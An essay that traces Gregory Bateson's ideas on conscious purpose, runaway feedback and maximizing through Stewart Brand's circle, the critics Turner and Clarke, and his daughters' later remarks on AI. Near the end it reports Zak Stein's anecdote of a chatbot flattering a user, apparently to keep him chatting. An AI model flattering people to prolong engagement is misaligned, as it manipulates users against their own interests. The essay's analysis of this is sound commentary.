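# Later readings of Gregory Bateson as a forerunner of worries about misaligned AI

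## What did Bateson warn about?

Gregory Bateson (1904–1980) was an English anthropologist and an early member of the cybernetics movement, which studied how systems regulate themselves through feedback and information. In the 1960s he began to warn that conscious purpose, his term for goal-directed awareness, takes in only parts of the systems it acts on, and that people with powerful technology can wreck those systems while meaning well. Several later writers have read this as an early form of the worry that a capable AI with a badly chosen goal will pursue it at the expense of everything the goal leaves out. Bateson wrote little about computers, and his warning was mostly about people and their institutions.

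Bateson was the son of the geneticist William Bateson and did his early fieldwork among the Iatmul of New Guinea and, with Margaret Mead, in Bali. After the Second World War he joined the Macy conferences, where Norbert Wiener, John von Neumann and others worked out the ideas of cybernetics. He wrote in the foreword to *Steps to an Ecology of Mind* (1972) that his debt to them was evident in everything he had written since the war. From 1949 to 1962 he worked at a veterans' hospital in Palo Alto, where he and his colleagues developed the double-bind theory of schizophrenia. He then studied dolphins in the Virgin Islands and Hawaii. The New York Review of Books said he was never an orthodox academic. He moved between these fields by analogy, and his work consists mostly of arguments rather than experiments.

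Feedback occurs when a change in one part of a system travels around a loop and affects that part again. Negative feedback counteracts the original change, as when a thermostat turns on the furnace in a cold room. Positive feedback amplifies the change, and runaway is the growing change that results when nothing holds positive feedback in check. The remaining terms come from the study of AI, and Bateson did not use them in this sense. Objective misspecification means giving an AI system a goal that differs from what its designers want. A proxy is a measurable stand-in for what people really want, such as clicks for a reader's interest. Optimization pressure is how hard a system searches for whatever scores highest on its objective.

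Bateson distinguished the two kinds of loop by tracing each as a chain. In one kind, more of A brings more of B, more of B brings more of C, and so on until more of N brings more of A. Given a supply of energy, this loop runs faster and faster. The other kind corrects itself because it has links in which more of one thing brings less of the next. The number of these links has to be odd, since two reversals cancel. He added that the same physical circuit can behave either way, depending on its load and timing.

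### The 1968 paper

Bateson made his case most concisely in "Effects of Conscious Purpose on Human Adaptation," the position paper for a conference he chaired at Burg Wartenstein, Austria, in July 1968. The paper has twenty short numbered sections, and *Conscious Purpose in 2010* (Guddemi, 2010) is a useful guide to them.

Bateson starts with living systems such as organisms, societies and ecosystems. Each contains parts, such as populations or arms races, that would grow exponentially if nothing corrected them. Feedback loops hold these parts steady by letting something else vary, as the governor on a steam engine keeps the speed constant by altering the fuel supply. Whatever varies may have regulators of its own, so a disturbance at one point spreads, and in time the whole system can come to depend on the disturbance. Bateson's example is Prohibition. American society kept up its supply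 of alcohol, and this created bootleggers, who in turn changed the police. When repeal came up, one could expect the bootleggers, and possibly the police, to want Prohibition to stay.

If a system is pushed hard enough, some part of it escapes its controls and grows exponentially. Something will eventually stop that growth, but may itself do harm. Starvation, for example, will limit a herd, but it will also leave the survivors malnourished and the pasture overgrazed, perhaps irreversibly. Healthy bodies avoid this by reacting to a signal that is fairly harmless in itself. Excess carbon dioxide drives breathing well before oxygen runs short, and a diver who learns to ignore it is in serious danger. In modern terms, carbon dioxide is a proxy, and Bateson thought relying on it was a good arrangement.

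Bateson then argues that consciousness cannot report everything that goes on in a mind, much as a television set cannot show the workings of all its own parts on its screen. Each extra report would need extra circuitry, and the workings of that circuitry would need reporting too. Consciousness must therefore be selective, and Bateson thought that purpose strongly influenced the selection. A lecturer, for example, notices who in the room is following because that is what the lecturer wants to know. Because the selection is not random, the picture of the world on which a person acts must differ from the world systematically, and more observations of the same kind will not average the error away.

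Bateson argued that reasoning from a purpose overlooks loops. Someone who wants D finds that C would bring it about and that B would bring about C, and so sets to work on B. If the mind and the world consist largely of circuits, a person who reasons in a straight line like this will see only what Bateson called "arcs of circuits," and will try to change one variable without understanding the network that holds it in place.

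The argument depends mostly on this step, which Bateson offered as a suggestion. He wrote that very little was known about the rules by which consciousness selects, and that its effects on the rest of the mind were almost unknown and urgently needed investigation. The paper contains no measurements. Purpose could also skew the sample without excluding loops in particular. For example, a forester who wants the forest to be standing in a century has good reason to study the loops. The argument seems strongest for narrow or short-term purposes, which are the kind in most of Bateson's examples.

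Bateson himself asked why we should worry now if people have acted on purposes for a million years. He answered by pointing to technology. While other species mostly change themselves, humans habitually change their surroundings, and their power to do so had grown very fast over the previous hundred years. They could now wreck themselves and their environment "with the very best of conscious intentions."

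Bateson's best worked example is the insecticide DDT, which he discussed in testimony to a committee of the Hawaii state senate in March 1970. DDT came into use for two good purposes, protecting crops and saving people from malaria. By 1950 scientists knew that it was seriously toxic to many other animals. Meanwhile, industry had committed itself to making it, the target insects were becoming immune, the animals that ate those insects were dying off, and the human population that DDT helped to feed was growing. Bateson said the world had become addicted to a stopgap. His analysis of the problem's structure was better than his forecast that all the fish-eating birds were doomed, which turned out to be wrong.

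### The apes in the garden

Bateson made the same argument through a story in *Conscious Purpose versus Nature*, a lecture to a London conference on the "dialectics of liberation", dated August 1968 in the reprint. In the story, many hundreds of species lived in balance in a garden, among them two apes who were cleverer than the other animals. A fruit hung too high for them to reach, so they began to think purposively, which was their mistake. The male, Adam, put a box under the tree but still could not reach, so he put a second box on the first and got the apple.

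Adam and Eve were almost drunk with excitement at this way of doing things, which Bateson sums up as "Make a plan, ABC and you get D." They went on to do everything the planned way and stopped thinking of themselves or the garden as a connected system, which Bateson describes as casting out God. Soon the topsoil disappeared. Some plants became weeds, some animals became pests, and gardening got much harder. Adam concluded that he should never have eaten the apple and that God was vengeful.

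Adam's plan gets him the apple he wanted, but the damage comes through soil and species he never considered. Bateson also used the story to argue that someone who cannot see himself as part of the system that has gone wrong will blame either the others in it or himself. He supposed that President Johnson was in this position over Vietnam, having followed his purposes with common sense and ended up in a mess. Emergencies also shorten everyone's planning, so the next decision is even narrower than the last. Bateson cautioned that a parable is an explanatory device, not evidence about how people behave.

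### Companies, and what might correct them

In the conference paper, Bateson gives one more reason for urgency, the one that bears most directly on organizations. He says society had filled up with "self-maximizing entities" such as trusts, companies, political parties, unions, financial agencies, and nations. The law treats many of them as something like persons, but he says that biologically they are "aggregates of parts of persons," not persons or even groups of whole persons.

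Bateson gives the example of a Mr. Smith, who sits on a company's board. When Smith enters the boardroom, his colleagues expect him to think only about the purposes of the company, or of the part of it he represents, and to leave his affections, tastes and other concerns outside. Ideally for the company, he would act as "a pure, uncorrected consciousness." Bateson adds that this is, mercifully, not entirely possible, and that some company decisions still reflect wider and wiser parts of the directors' minds. On this account, the danger grows as an organization gets better at keeping its members to its purposes.

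Bateson thought purpose narrows what people take in, so his remedies are activities in which purpose does not do all the selecting. He lists love first, and borrows the philosopher Martin Buber's distinction between "I–Thou" and "I–It" relations. I–It relations are how people normally deal with objects, and how they deal with one another when purpose matters more than love. He thought an I–Thou relation with a society or an ecosystem was at least conceivable. He then lists the arts and humanities, which engage more of the mind than people are conscious of; contact with animals and the natural world, which "perhaps—sometimes" breeds wisdom; and religion.

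In the London lecture he added humility, and insisted that he meant it as an item of scientific philosophy, because a part can never control the whole. He pointed out that even Goebbels needed spies to tell him what Germans were saying about his propaganda, and so had to respond to the public he was supposed to control. Bateson was less enthusiastic about psychedelic drugs, which many in the 1960s hoped would widen consciousness. He suspected that they merely swapped one partial view of the self for another.

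Bateson's list of correctives takes up about a page and does not amount to a design. His only comment on how any of them would get into Mr. Smith's boardroom is that the "sensitivity groups" then forming in impersonal organizations were of special interest. But he did not scorn ordinary institutions. The Hawaii testimony supported a bill, which passed, to set up a state office of environmental quality and a related university center.

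### On maximizing

The phrase "self-maximizing" drew on Bateson's earlier work. In the 1930s he had coined the word "schismogenesis" for escalation between parties who react to each other. In the symmetrical form, both sides do the same thing, as when two clans answer each other's boasts and drive each other to greater excess. In the complementary form, they do different things that fit together, as when submission encourages assertiveness, which brings more submission. Writing before the war, Bateson thought the nations of Europe had advanced far into the symmetrical form.

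Later he tried to state the idea with L. F. Richardson's equations for arms races. As Bateson gives them, A's rate of arming is proportional to B − A, the amount by which B is ahead, and B's rate is proportional to A − B. Taken literally, these equations let the side that is behind catch up, and then the race stops. For the race to escalate, each side must want more than to catch up, such as a lead over the other. For the complementary form he reversed the signs, so that the side that is ahead moves further ahead, the other falls back, and the gap widens by itself.

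Bateson came to see that all this assumed people try to maximize some simple thing, such as prestige, and Bali made him doubt that assumption. In his 1949 essay "Bali: The Value System of a Steady State," he reported that he had not found schismogenic sequences there. Two men who had quarreled would register the quarrel with the Rajah's local representative, agreeing that whichever of them spoke to the other would pay a fine or make an offering. Few Balinese tried to accumulate wealth, and their neighbors thought those few odd. Most saved until they had enough for a ceremony and then spent it lavishly. When a village sold an animal from its herd, the rule was that "the village does not lose," which set a minimum price but did not require the village to get as much as possible.

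Bateson contrasted the Balinese with the players in von Neumann's theory of games. These players care about only one thing, measured on a single scale such as money, and are intelligent enough to solve any problem the game presents. They do not learn, cannot be permanently ruined, and never get bored. Bateson argued that mammals differ from such players even in their physiology. An animal cannot substitute calcium for vitamins, and it does not try to get as much as it can of either. It has to keep each within tolerable limits, and too much may be as harmful as too little.

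People can still be brought to behave like von Neumann's players. Bateson claimed that a setting people recognize as competitive will inevitably reduce their many values to a few simple ones, of which more is always better. The single scale therefore comes from the rules of the situation, and people still have their many needs. He thought this reduction had happened among the Iatmul and in twentieth-century America.

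He then built a small model of the alternative. It starts with competing players who can go bankrupt and an umpire who wants to prevent that and can change the rules. The umpire will be in more or less continual conflict with the players. Bateson next replaced the umpire with a village council of the players themselves, who compete during the day and look after the stability of the whole when they meet. Finally, he gave them habits that favor balance in daily life as well, and the result begins to look like Bali. For the theory, Bateson relied on the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby, who had argued that a complex system lasts only if something keeps any variable from being maximized, since any continued increase will end in irreversible change.

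The essay is less tidy than this makes it sound. Bateson noted that Balinese villages did push one quantity very high, the fine on a member who defied the village. He wrote that the Balinese seemed to maximize "something which we may call stability," but admitted that he was perhaps using the word highly metaphorically. He also mentioned that one Balinese kingdom set out to conquer the neighboring island of Lombok in the eighteenth century, and that nobody had studied the psychology of that episode. The ethnography is one observer's interpretation, and he said Balinese society gave only the beginnings of an account of how such a system corrects itself.

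Thirty years later, in *Mind and Nature* (1979), Bateson turned the point about calcium into a general rule that biology has no monotone values, meaning quantities of which more is always counted as better. Anything good for an organism, whether food, warmth, sex or entertainment, has an optimum amount, above which it becomes toxic and below which the organism is deprived. Bateson added that "we can even have too much psychotherapy." Money is the exception, since $1,001 is supposedly always preferable to $1,000. Bateson called the philosophy behind this preference totally antibiological, though he observed that living things can apparently be taught it. He suspected that money too becomes toxic past some point, judged by its effect on the people who own it.

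He followed this with a fable about size. A geneticist named Dr. Posif wins a Nobel Prize for breeding a horse twice as long, high and thick as a Clydesdale. Doubling every length multiplies areas by four and volumes by eight. The horse weighs eight times as much and needs eight times the food, but its gullet has only four times the normal cross section. Its skin is twice as thick and has only four times the area to shed the heat from eight times the flesh. It cannot stand without a crane, and Posif's staff have to hose it down continuously to keep it from cooking. Bateson's moral was that when one variable grows, it exposes a limit in another that nobody had needed to think about. Traffic, similarly, can build up for years with no visible effect until the roads suddenly jam.

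### On computers

Bateson's most pointed remarks about computers come from his April 1966 lecture "From Versailles to Cybernetics." He said that several governments were using game theory and computers to help decide their foreign policy. They would work out what the rules of international politics seemed to be, enter the distribution of weapons, strategic points and grievances, and ask the computer which move would give them the least chance of losing. Bateson observed that people are somewhat tempted to obey the answer because they feel a little less responsible than if they had made up their own minds.

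Bateson objected that anyone who takes the computer's advice endorses the rules they fed into it, even if it calculates correctly. Opposing governments also have computers and are endorsing their own version of the rules, so the rules of international life grow more and more rigid. He thought the rules themselves needed to change. Earlier in the lecture, he had used a thermostat to distinguish between acting within a set of rules and changing them. The furnace goes on and off with the weather, but the thermostat's setting stays the same until someone changes it. Similarly, a computer that finds the best move in a fixed game leaves the rules of the game unchanged.

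Bateson did not describe the computer as wanting anything, and he was reluctant to treat it as a separate thinker. In his 1969 paper "Pathologies of Epistemology," he argued that a computer does not think. The man, the computer and the environment think together, because the whole circuit engages in trial and error and the lines we draw between its parts are artificial. He reasoned in the same way about a blind man's stick. Explaining how the man gets down the street requires the street, the stick and the man, and it is pointless to ask where along the stick his mind ends. Bateson made one small exception for a computer that controls its own internal temperature, which he considered, to that extent, to be doing some simple thinking of its own.

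In a later comment, Bateson said that logic cannot simulate all sequences of cause and effect. He thought people had the question backward when they asked whether a computer could simulate all the processes of logic. An electric buzzer shows why logic falls short. When its contact closes, a magnet switches on and pulls the contact open; the magnet then switches off and the contact closes again. This makes sense as a sequence in time, but written as timeless logic it becomes "if the contact is closed, then it is open," which is a contradiction. A description of circular causes has to include time, which he thought straight-line reasoning left out.

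Bateson did not object to the machines themselves. In 1970, for a conference with city planners from the New York mayor's office, he sketched what a healthy "high" civilization would need. He included whatever gadgets would promote, maintain and even increase wisdom, and said that these might well include computers.

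## How did Stewart Brand use Bateson, and how does Fred Turner judge it?

Stewart Brand, a publisher who had studied biology at Stanford, was one of Bateson's most energetic promoters in the 1970s, when he was also writing enthusiastically about computers. In 1968 he started the Whole Earth Catalog, a guide to books, tools and ideas for people who wanted to educate themselves and shape their own surroundings. The 1971 edition was a best-seller and won a National Book Award. The blog post *WEC: SB on Bateson* reproduces the Catalog's statement of purpose, which opened with "We are as gods and might as well get good at it." Bateson would hardly have said this, since he held that a part can never control the whole.

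Brand read *Steps to an Ecology of Mind* in the summer of 1972. He writes in *II Cybernetic Frontiers* (Brand, 1974) that he had spent three years going through books for the Catalog without finding one that connected cybernetic and religious thinking about whole systems, and that Bateson's book began to do so. In a headnote to the *Whole Earth Epilog*, the Catalog's 1974 sequel, he wrote that Bateson had convinced him that much more of whole systems could be understood than he had thought, and also that much more lay "wholesomely beyond understanding." He thought that even mood and paradox could be treated rigorously, and that cybernetics was the best tool for it.

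In the version of the note in *WEC: SB on Bateson*, Brand says that Bateson "kept a healthy distance from computers," but does not explain why that distance was healthy. He also advises reading the book backward, starting with the broad essays on mind and ecology. That part of the book includes the papers on conscious purpose, so readers who followed his advice would have reached them early.

### Bateson and the hackers

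*II Cybernetic Frontiers* consists of two magazine articles, one on Bateson and one on computer hackers. Brand thought the hackers article was better, but he put Bateson first because he expected Bateson's ideas to affect nearly everybody indirectly. He wrote in the preface that his two subjects were opposites in their relation to computing machines, but that both undermined people's pride in acting with conscious purpose.

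The Bateson article is mostly an interview. Its best illustration is the South Downs, the chalk hills in England where Bateson collected beetles and flowers at the age of twelve. Sheep and rabbits kept the turf about an inch high, and thirty or forty species of plants grew in it. After cars arrived, the sheep kept getting onto the roads and fencing the hills cost too much, so the sheep had to go. The rabbits kept the turf short for some years, until people exterminated them with a virus. When Bateson went back in the late 1960s, the turf was three feet high and contained about five species. Nobody had set out to change it. Bateson defined pathology as whatever destroys this richness, and Brand concluded that for Bateson health was complexity.

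Brand also put the argument about purpose into his own words, writing that people who want nature to fit their plan are asking for increasing trouble, because insistent control leads to frustration, which leads to more insistent control. His description of this runaway seems a fair extension of what Bateson had told him, that the pathology lies in wanting control, since nobody ever gets it. When Brand asked what to do about all this, Bateson replied that asking the question already chopped up the system. Brand had also meant to ask what could do for a whole civilization what Alcoholics Anonymous does for a drinker, but they never got to it.

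In the interview, Bateson added to his case against measuring everything on one scale. He recalled that the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch was fascinated by preferences that run in a circle, where someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. No single scale can represent these, because A would have to score higher than itself. Bateson said this indicated that the whole of economics was probably founded on a fallacy. That seems too quick. Circular preferences are possible, but he gave Brand no evidence of how common they are or how much they matter in practice.

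Bateson was also unhappy with what engineers had done to cybernetics. He called the thinking behind the words "input" and "output" monstrously bad because the engineer studies what goes into a device and what comes out, but ignores the rest of the loop, in which the output travels through the environment and comes back as input. He thought that anyone who separates a device from its environment in this way is immediately set against the rest of the universe. He also repeated his old objection that game theory leaves the rules of the game unchanged.

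Brand then turned to computers, which he called "the sovereign domain of rational purpose." Even after thirty pages of Bateson, he began the second article by announcing that computers were coming to the people and that this was good news, "maybe the best since psychedelics."

Brand's main example was Spacewar, a game in which players steer spaceships around a screen and shoot at each other. Steve Russell and other young programmers invented it at MIT in 1962, and within weeks it was spreading to other research centers. Brand organized a tournament at Stanford's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory in October 1972, with beer and prizes from Rolling Stone. He liked that Spacewar had been part of nobody's grand scheme, yet had anticipated much of what computers would be good for, such as live graphics and communication between people. He complained that American life suffered from "a subservience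 to Plan that amounts to panic," in which people either ignored whatever they had not intended or blamed it on their enemies. This complaint is close to Bateson's thinking, and Brand had been reading Bateson that summer, but he did not mention him there.

Brand worried about computers. He wrote that rich and powerful institutions had used them to keep control from the top, and that computers made impressive oracles. He thought a computer fed nonsense would multiply the mistake and return it, and that a few "brilliantly stupid" computers could wreak havoc. His remedy was a great many modest ones, serving countless individual purposes and sometimes offsetting one another.

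Brand was therefore worried about who controlled the computers. Bateson's argument was about what any purpose leaves out, and it applies to individuals, such as Adam in the parable of the garden, as well as to institutions. It is also not obvious that setting computers against each other helps, since Bateson complained in 1966 that rival governments with their own computers were making the rules of international politics more rigid. Brand had printed a short version of that complaint about fifty pages before he recommended using computers to offset other computers. Still, Bateson's ideas give Brand's remedy some support. If health is complexity, many different users are probably safer than one central plan, because they are less likely to all make the same mistake.

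The dates partly explain the mismatch. The hackers article came out in December 1972, around the time of the first interview, and the Bateson article followed almost a year later. But when Brand wrote new epilogues to both in December 1973, he still drew no warning about computers from Bateson. He used Bateson to explain his own obsession with games. Bateson had told him that ideas evolve, rather than organisms, and Brand suggested that a game is an idea with its own growth and reproductive cycle.

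The same epilogue contains a much harsher view of artificial intelligence from a reader, Robert Seidman of Syracuse, New York. He had written to Rolling Stone about the Pentagon agency that funded much of the research Brand admired. He said the military was applying this work, or soon would, to a system of battlefield sensors whose programs were supposed to tell a water buffalo from a peasant child or a Viet Cong and then call in air strikes. Brand printed the objection without answering it. Nothing in it comes from Bateson. Brand also quoted Pam Hart, a programmer who had helped set up a community computer center in San Francisco. She had heard Bateson's analogy linking eggs and sperm to the behavior of women and men, and called it "garbage information."

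### The magazine and the 1976 conversation

In 1974 Brand launched CoEvolution Quarterly, which began as a supplement to the revived Catalog. He published Bateson in it repeatedly. One issue included a conversation between Bateson and Jerry Brown, the governor of California, and another included Bateson's essay "Number is Different from Quantity."

The most substantial of these pieces is *For God's Sake, Margaret* (Brand, 1976), a conversation with Bateson and Margaret Mead, who was married to Bateson in the 1930s and 1940s. Brand recorded it at Bateson's home near Santa Cruz. The title comes from a quarrel over whether an anthropologist should leave a film camera on a tripod.

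Bateson said that cyberneticians in the narrow sense had gone off into input and output, and Brand added, "They went off into computer science." Bateson agreed that computer science was a science of boxes. He said Norbert Wiener's cybernetics was about the whole circuit, including the environment and the person studying it. Brand compared the engineer's position outside the box to Martin Buber's I–It relation, which Bateson had contrasted with love. This is the closest Brand came to using Bateson to criticize computing. He was criticizing how engineers frame their subject, and he did not say that it would lead to harm.

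None of them objected to automatic machinery as such. Bateson explained how to build a device that steers a ship east across the Atlantic. If the device turns the rudder according to the compass error, the ship's momentum will carry it past east, and it will yaw from side to side all the way across. A second device can prevent this by measuring how fast the first is correcting the error and easing off before the ship reaches the right heading.

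Mead then asked why the United States had so much runaway feedback. Her example was a gasoline tax that could be spent only on roads. The tax pays for roads, which bring more cars, which burn more gasoline and so bring in more tax. Bateson answered that Americans tended to use "the value one can catch hold of, rather than the real value," as when prosecutors go after gangsters for their tax returns. The feedback then runs on a side variable, and nobody learns much about the underlying structure.

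Brand pointed out that Bateson had praised exactly this arrangement in the control of breathing by carbon dioxide. "This is exactly the problem," Bateson said, and asked when one should do it and when not. His only answer was a rule he had once proposed, never to regulate by the variable that kills you, because by the time it moves it is too late. Mead agreed, and said that to get a child to eat spinach it is better to promise a trip to the circus than ice cream, because then a child who wants to fight will not fight over food.

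In modern terms, they were discussing when to trust a proxy, and Brand's question got Bateson to admit that he had no general answer. This exchange bears more directly on badly chosen objectives than anything in *II Cybernetic Frontiers*. But the examples were taxes, gangsters and children, and neither Brand nor his guests connected the problem to computers.

### Turner's history

Fred Turner, a former journalist who teaches communication at Stanford, has written the main critical history of Brand's circle. In a published conversation with Jandric, Turner says that he went back to graduate school in 1996, saw a copy of Wired magazine, and could not believe that Brand, a hero of the 1960s counterculture, was in it promoting computers. The resulting book, *From counterculture to cyberculture* (Turner, 2006), argues that Brand's network of people and publications brought bohemian San Francisco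 together with the new technology industry to its south.

In the chapter published separately as *Stewart Brand Meets the Cybernetic Counterculture*, Turner starts well before Bateson, quoting the diary that Brand kept as a student in 1957. Brand feared that a Soviet invasion would make him a gear in a machine and take away his will. The biologist Paul Ehrlich's classes at Stanford then gave him a picture of nature in which order came from many varied individuals, with nobody in command. According to Turner, Brand valued systems thinking because it seemed to promise personal freedom from hierarchies. That would explain why the worries in *II Cybernetic Frontiers* are about central control.

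Turner discusses Bateson in his fourth chapter, which opens with a 1995 Time article by Brand headlined "We Owe It All to the Hippies." In Turner's account, Brand turned away from the computer industry and toward Bateson in the mid-1970s. Brand took from Bateson a vision of the material world as an information system and used it to imagine new places to live, including space colonies. He returned to computers in the early 1980s and helped found the WELL, an early online community, in 1985.

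Turner describes how Bateson's ideas came to serve technological optimism. Bateson had argued that mind runs through whole circuits of people, tools and surroundings, and he meant this to make people humbler. But someone who already likes building things can take the same idea as encouragement, since a well-designed habitat or network then looks like one more living system. The fall 1975 issue of CoEvolution Quarterly fits this account. It ran several pieces on the physicist Gerard O'Neill's plans for space colonies, followed directly by Bateson's conversation with Governor Brown. The following year, Mead told Brand that such colonies interested her because isolated groups could grow different from one another, and Bateson also valued diversity.

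The vocabulary later reached corporations. In a preface to *Aux sources de l'utopie numérique*, the French edition of Turner's book, the sociologist Dominique Cardon writes that the Global Business Network, a consultancy Brand helped create in 1987, used the language of self-organizing systems to teach executives new styles of management. Bateson had counted companies among the self-maximizing entities that made conscious purpose dangerous.

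Turner judges the circle as a whole severely. In *Fred Turner, From Counterculture to Cyberculture*, a review, the film and media scholar McCarthy (2008) quotes his conclusion that the talk of free-flowing information hid the factories, cables and toxic chemicals the Internet depended on, and the laborers who handled them. Turner wrote that the promoters denied depending on anyone but themselves. McCarthy accepts his account and adds that the politics of personal transformation was profoundly apolitical. Her review does not mention Bateson, but Turner's criticism resembles Bateson's own objection to purposive thinking, that people who think this way see one arc of a circuit and miss the rest.

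Turner's sequence may be a little too simple. In an introduction to the chapter on the counterculture, the literary agent John Brockman quotes Brand as saying that by 1975 the magazine had a regular section on the personal computer. So Brand seems to have stayed interested in computers while he was promoting Bateson.

### Clarke's reply

Bruce Clarke, a scholar of literature and science, describes the same circle much more sympathetically. In his *Introduction to the Cybernetic Countercultures Intensive*, he credits the circle with "organic cybernetics," a study of systems that starts from living things. The phrase comes from Brand, who announced in 1974 that he would print material on "cybernetics (well, organic cybernetics)." Clarke reads the parenthesis as Brand inadvertently declaring that living systems came first, even while he was reporting on the hackers.

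Clarke has stronger evidence than the parenthesis. He shows that Brand used his magazine and his money to support people who shared Bateson's objections to engineering. Brand's foundation gave $10,000 toward *Cybernetics of Cybernetics*, a volume the physicist Heinz von Foerster produced with his students. In 1975 Brand ran an article on the Gaia hypothesis, which treats the Earth's atmosphere as part of a self-regulating living system. The following year the magazine published an interview with the biologist Francisco Varela, who said engineers had seized on Wiener's idea of feedback and made it look hierarchical by adding an outside reference signal and separating input from output.

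Clarke also describes how Bateson resisted a grand theory that Brand had offered his contributors for comment. "Sagan's Conjecture" held that a system gains or loses order depending on whether each pulse of energy through it is weaker or stronger than its weakest bond. Bateson asked about a family whose members trust one another until someone says that one of them is a spy. The family's order collapses, but not because of the energy in the remark.

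Clarke mostly documents what Brand published and supported, while Turner looks at what Brand's network made of Bateson and where it ended up, so their accounts conflict less than they first seem to. Clarke's evidence makes it hard to argue that Brand merely borrowed Bateson's prestige, since Brand printed Bateson's criticisms of engineers at length and paid for more work along the same lines. But Brand still returned to computers with his enthusiasm intact, and Bateson's daughter Mary Catherine later complained that gadgets had won out over systems theory. Brand brought Bateson to new readers, but other writers applied Bateson's warning to AI.

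## How have Bateson's daughters and later writers applied the warning to AI?

Both of Bateson's daughters and a few writers outside the family who know his work have spoken publicly about AI. Most of them worry about what people fail to notice when they build and use a machine, and say little about the goal people give it. Their worry is closer to Bateson's own subject than the choice of goal is.

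### Side effects and missing knowledge

Mary Catherine Bateson, an anthropologist and the daughter of Gregory Bateson and Margaret Mead, took part in the 1968 conference on conscious purpose. Guddemi notes that the conference produced no proceedings and that she wrote a personal account instead, *Our Own Metaphor*. In *How to Be a Systems Thinker* (Bateson, 2018), she connected her father's argument to computers.

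She says her father came to environmentalism through his argument about human purposes. People were doing many things to the planet without recognizing the side effects. Her own example is that taller factory chimneys reduced smog, but the fumes traveled farther and came down as acid rain. She also more or less updated his story about Prohibition, saying that punitive policing does not solve drug addiction but does create jobs for police and prison guards.

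She then tried to apply the point to computers, using drugs as a comparison. People first ask whether a new drug works, and she thought they should next ask what else it does. Some drugs leave the market every year because their long-term side effects may be worse than the illness. "What the analog to that in the computer world is, I don't know," she wrote.

She also said that people set up a procedure for solving a problem and supply the data, but give the machine no way to find out what other information it needs before it starts. The machine will then make projections without important facts and with no sign that anything is missing. She called this a lack of humility. She admitted that people have the same trouble, since we take a while to solve a problem and even longer to realize what we would have needed to know.

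Mary Catherine Bateson was writing about programs that lack information, which is a different fault from having a bad objective. Suppose a program schedules production in a factory, and its data don't show that one of the processes pollutes a river. Adding that information will help only if the program's goal gives some weight to avoiding pollution. A program whose only goal is output could have full information about the river and still schedule the polluting process.

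Her drug comparison could go further. In a drug trial, testers give people the drug and look for harm, including harm they did not expect. People could test an AI system in much the same way, by giving it a task and checking what else it changed, without relying on the system to predict its own side effects. This would catch some bad objectives as well as some gaps in knowledge, but only those that showed up during the test.

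She came nearest to the subject of badly chosen goals when she discussed metaphors. Americans declare war on drugs, poverty and cancer without asking whether war is a suitable description. She thought the war on poverty failed partly because poverty is not something anyone can defeat. A machine that did exactly what people asked would not help here, because they had already misdescribed what they wanted.

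Her view of AI's limits describes the AI of 2018. She thought people were overestimating it, and she called it great for computation and arithmetic but short of imagination and humor. Current systems do far more than that. A chatbot can also ask its user for missing information, so her complaint no longer holds as she put it, though a narrower version may, because a system that can ask questions does not necessarily ask the ones that matter.

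### Broken relationships

Nora Bateson, Mary Catherine's half-sister, is a filmmaker and the president of the International Bateson Institute. In October 2025 she discussed AI on Nate Hagens's podcast, The Great Simplification, with Zak Stein, who studies education and technology. She said that her subject was life, not AI, and that she had come to raise a cautionary flag.

She sees AI as the latest in a long line of industrial technologies. In her account, industry learned to produce things by removing people's ability to see the relationships those things belonged to. Once someone has cut a plant, a mineral or a person out of its relationships, exploiting it is not hard to justify. People then ask how to optimize for productivity, making more of the thing faster and more cheaply. She was not against technology as such, and said she was grateful for plenty of it.

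This resembles her father's complaint that people see only arcs of circuits, but he gave a different cause. He thought purpose narrowed what anyone could take in, and he began the story with two apes and an apple. She put most of the blame on industrial history, though she said that the urge to control things was much older and that she did not know when it began. She never mentioned conscious purpose in the conversation. She was talking about people optimizing the living world, and she did not discuss what an AI system itself might be optimizing.

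She also recalled her father's warning against describing living things in the language of machines. He thought it was fine to pat the car's dashboard and coax it up a hill, but nobody should think of replacing a family member like a distributor cap. She thought that with chatbots, people now do the reverse and treat a machine as if it were alive. When someone in an audience asked him what sanity was, she recalled, he said it was the ability to perceive your own epistemology, meaning the way you make sense of the world. She worried that people whose search histories give them different answers to the same question will stop living in the same world.

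Nora Bateson worries mainly about what talking to machines does to people. When two people meet, they pick up each other's breathing, smell, tone and blinking, much of it unconsciously. She calls this kind of information, which depends on context and relationships, "warm data." A chatbot leaves nearly all of it out. She compared chatbot users to her corgis in front of a mirror. The dogs see enough to recognize a dog, but the reflection will not turn around or let them sniff it, and they get agitated.

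Nora Bateson's remedy is the Warm Data Lab, a structured conversation between people. Participants answer a shared question with personal stories, moving between groups that each discuss it in a different context, such as health, the economy or politics. Someone who joins a new group may wonder why they had not been thinking about what the others were discussing, and she values these moments because they reveal habits of perception. She also thinks it matters that the stories combine outside "the conscious verbal space." Her father recommended love, art and contact with animals for similar reasons. The podcast offered little evidence for the method. Hagens recalled that he did most of the talking in his first groups and hardly any by the fourth or fifth. When he suggested that gratitude for being human might be the antidote to losing our humanity, Nora Bateson said only that it would help.

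Stein's phrase "narrow metric optimization" is the one on the podcast that sounds most like AI safety. He was talking about how psychologists define intelligence in a way they can measure, as with IQ, and people then keep using the word "intelligence" as if the measure covered everything it used to mean. This is a good description of a proxy replacing the real thing, but Stein applied it to how people think about intelligence, not to a goal given to an AI system.

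Stein illustrates the same point more clearly by comparing AI use with weightlifting. One person trains in a gym and another puts on a powered exoskeleton. Six weeks later both can lift heavier weights, but the second person's muscles have weakened. Anyone who recorded only the weight lifted would see no difference. Stein worried about students who hand in good essays written with a chatbot and never learn to write.

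Stein came closest to discussing a machine's objective in a story about his brother-in-law, who had asked a chatbot for help installing solar panels. It told him that he was one of a hundred people who had ever asked that question. Stein thinks the remark was meant to keep him chatting, since a man who has learned what he needs will leave to install his panels. One flattering remark is weak evidence of intent. If Stein is right, the chatbot behaved as the company wanted, so the problem is a conflict between the company's interests and its customers', not a misspecified objective.

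### Companies bound to profit

Guddemi, the anthropologist whose guide to the 1968 paper came out in 2010, dealt with objectives more directly than either daughter. He called Bateson's warning prescient and applied it to ecology and companies, but did not mention AI.

In discussing companies, Guddemi took up Bateson's Mr. Smith, who has to leave most of himself outside the boardroom, and added a legal reason for this. A fiduciary duty originally meant that someone acting for another person had to put that person's interests first. He argues that companies now treat their duty to shareholders as a requirement to maximize profit, and concern for anyone else as permitted at best. In his view, this turns a decent idea into an excuse for taking no more care of the environment than regulations require.

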